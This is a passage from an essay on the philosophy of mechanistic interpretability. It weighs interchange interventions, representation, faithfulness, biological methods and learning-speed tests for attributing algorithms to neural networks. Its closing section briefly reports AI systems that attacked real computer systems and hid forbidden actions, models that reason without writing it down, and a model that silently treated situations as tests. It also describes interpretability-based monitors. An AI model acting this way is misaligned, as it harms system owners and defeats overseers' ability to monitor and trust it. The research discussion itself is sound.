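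The method predicts less than an algorithm ideally would. Researchers must run the model on the new prompt and examine its internal state, and they learn only whether the answer is likely to be right. Someone who knows that a network adds with the Pizza algorithm can say in advance which pairs of numbers it will have difficulty adding. Huang and colleagues also used only one algorithm per task, so we do not know whether a wrong algorithm that passed the interchange test would have predicted errors just as well.

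Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only partly tracked predictive success. Predictions improved as IIA rose, but stopped improving once IIA was close to 100%. Some locations in early layers had high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those values correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that when two locations have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's errors. This tie-breaker is useful and does not depend on anyone's judgement of which maps look natural.

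### When a state represents something

Explanations of behaviour often mention content as well as causes. If we say that a network answered "alike" because it registered that the second pair matched, we mean that one of its internal states represented the match. The state is the vehicle and the match is its content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, so it is hard to tell whether a finding concerns the vehicle or the content.

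In the trained same/different network, the vehicle for B₂ is a group of coordinates that DAS found by rotating a hidden layer. Each of the three conditions for representation requires its own evidence:

- **Information.** The coordinates must differ depending on whether the second pair matches. They do, and they don't record which objects are in the pair.
- **Use.** The network must use this information in the task. Copying the coordinates from another run changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, which is good evidence of use. But parasite features can pass the same test, so researchers should also check that later layers read the coordinates when nobody interferes.
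- **Possible misrepresentation.** The coordinates must be able to get the match wrong. If we copy them from a run with a mismatched pair into one where the pair matches, the network gives the answer that would be right for a mismatch.

A natural error would be more convincing than this one, which the experimenter caused, but this network makes none on its task. A language model that misjudges prices in lira might provide one. If its variable for "above the lower limit" had the wrong value, and the later steps then worked normally, we could say exactly what the model had misrepresented.

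The three conditions do not determine which vehicles to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that M*, the circuit that computes its final answer in a single gate, satisfies all three for "the first two shapes are the same". The vehicle in that case is an operation that rewires some of the gates, not a state of the circuit, so anyone who finds M* an implausible case has to object to the vehicle.

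One reason to object comes from Shea (2007), who allows talk of representation only when the supposed representations are central to how a system generalises. The lookup table for the two-bit network would fail this requirement because it covers only the inputs its builder listed. The requirement also seems to rule out any representation in a system that will only ever receive four inputs, which is surprising if the system has clear internal steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the restriction sensible when the aim is to predict behaviour on an open-ended task.

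### Discoveries or tools

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that the explanation is already in the network and that researchers have to extract it. They call the ideal version the ur-explanation, which consists of the computations over learned representations that lead from the input to the output. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer match the network's activations. An explanation that gets every output right but has different intermediate values is therefore unfaithful.

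To compare an explanation's values with activations, we need a map between them. An explanation might give the value "the first pair matches", while the layer contains a list of numbers. If we can choose the map freely, rival explanations can match equally well. Researchers counted thousands of valid interpretations of one small XOR network, which is hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that each network has only one ur-explanation. The complete list of a network's multiplications and additions would be unique, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard that as a good explanation.

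Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. They expect different purposes to favour different divisions, and they reject the search for "one true decomposition". Similarly, biologists can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only correct one.

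This works well for explanations that differ only in their level of detail, but the two recipes in the four-unit XOR network disagree at the same level, and neither is complete for any purpose. We also need to explain why one division predicts new behaviour better than another. The most likely reason is that the better division corresponds more closely to what happens inside the network, but Williams and colleagues hoped to avoid using that correspondence as a standard.

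### Methods from biology and the case for optimism

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend studying large networks the way biologists study organisms. Researchers divide a behaviour into smaller functions, look for the parts that perform them, test those parts by experiment, and revise their account as evidence accumulates. The resulting account should describe how the parts are organised to produce the behaviour.

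One example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers found neurons that respond to curves and traced their inputs back through the earlier layers. Simple filters feed into line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed into the later curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few sentences. Tests with artificial images showed that the neurons respond to curves whatever their colour and whether or not the shape is filled in. One of the researchers then followed the description to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. This shows that the described steps are enough to detect curves and, together with the tracing, is good evidence that InceptionV1 follows them.

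Kästner and Crook also describe how knowing about one component can help people anticipate failures, even without an algorithm for the whole network. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the cause would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this makes the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

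The best objection comes from Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment, in which standard neuroscience methods failed to reveal how a simple, fully documented chip works. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about understanding AI than brains because researchers know a network's weights and can run any experiment on it. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip. Kästner and Crook could fairly reply that they recommend repeated, coordinated tests of specific hypotheses, while the chip study applied each method once and naively. The curve circuit supports that reply, although it covers only the first five layers of one image classifier.

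Biological methods produce useful explanations only if people can understand the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that they can the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability needs it to succeed. But this need is not evidence that the assumption is true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. Kästner and Crook answer that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar subjects, and they see little reason to think that networks contain anything humans cannot understand.

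Cammarata has more direct evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data. At least some of the original obscurity therefore came from the network's design rather than from alien concepts. Showing that people can also follow how such neurons combine in a long computation would take further work.

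### Short descriptions

The curve circuit would also satisfy Seiller's requirement that an algorithm be much shorter than the program that implements it. There is some reason to expect that networks that generalise well can be described briefly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that both people and neural networks favour compressed solutions when they learn. The principles that let us describe a task briefly may therefore be close to those a good learner uses to solve it.

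Brevity is a doubtful test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Suppose a language model does arithmetic with thousands of narrow rules, and researchers confirm by experiment what each rule does. The full list of rules might be almost as long as the relevant weights, so by Seiller's standard the model would have no succinct algorithm. Yet the researchers would know its procedure in detail. Brevity can also hide steps that a network performs. If a network computes values and then cancels them, its shortest description would omit those steps. It therefore seems better to treat brevity as a virtue of explanations than as a requirement for implementation.

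### How fast a network learns something else

Most of these accounts involve looking for an algorithm's steps inside the network. Morrison proposes instead that how quickly a network learns other functions determines which algorithm it implements. For example, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) always give the same answer. Changing 2x + 2 into 4x + 2 takes one adjustment, and changing it into 4x + 4 takes two. But changing 2(x + 1) into 4x + 4, written as 4(x + 1), takes one adjustment, and changing it into 4x + 2, written as 4(x + ½), takes two. A network that had only memorised four answers would need four adjustments to learn either function.

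Morrison trained two networks on 2x + 2, using the same layout but different starting weights, then trained them further on other functions. The first was faster at learning functions such as 4x + 4 and 8x + 8, and the second at learning functions such as 4x + 2 and 8x + 2. He concludes that the first does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the second does not implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2. The test finds a difference between networks that compute the same function, and it doesn't require identifying a variable.

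It is less clear that the difference lies in their algorithms. Morrison accepts that, on his definition, the algorithm depends on the learning rule and the training data. Two copies of a network with identical weights and activations could then count as running different algorithms because their owners planned to train them by different methods.

The number of adjustments also depends on how we write the algorithm. Take the toy network that adds first, with h = x + 1 and output 2h. Doubling the last weight changes the output to 4x + 4, while doubling the first weight makes h = 2x + 1 and the output 4x + 2. Each is a single adjustment, but the second is easy to miss in the formula 2(x + 1), which leaves out the 1 that multiplies x. Gradient descent also adjusts all the weights together, so the number of adjustments is at best a rough guide to learning speed. Learning speed is good evidence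 about how a network will respond to further training, but weaker evidence about the steps it follows now.

### Why laboratories have changed their priorities

The new priorities Lindsey announced at Anthropic in December 2026 favour work likely to help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who only read its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

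Some newer methods do not look for an algorithm. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild it from the description. The better the rebuilt activation, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported this.

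A successful reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation. It does not show that the model uses that information, or even that the description is true as a reader would understand it, because training rewards only the reconstruction. Lindsey says that tools of this kind already form the basis of monitors at Anthropic but are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

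A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues against this trend because researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on in a model.

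Two teams that had tried to reverse engineer large models judged that other work would be more productive, which is evidence against complete explanations arriving soon. But their decisions would make sense even if every model ran an algorithm that people could eventually understand, because the safety problems already exist. The decisions also provide little evidence about whether networks implement algorithms, since the causal evidence from small networks doesn't depend on what the laboratories work on next. A better reason for doubt would be a network that handled new inputs well even though no description much shorter than its weights could predict its behaviour. That would be hard to establish, because there is no general method for finding the shortest description.
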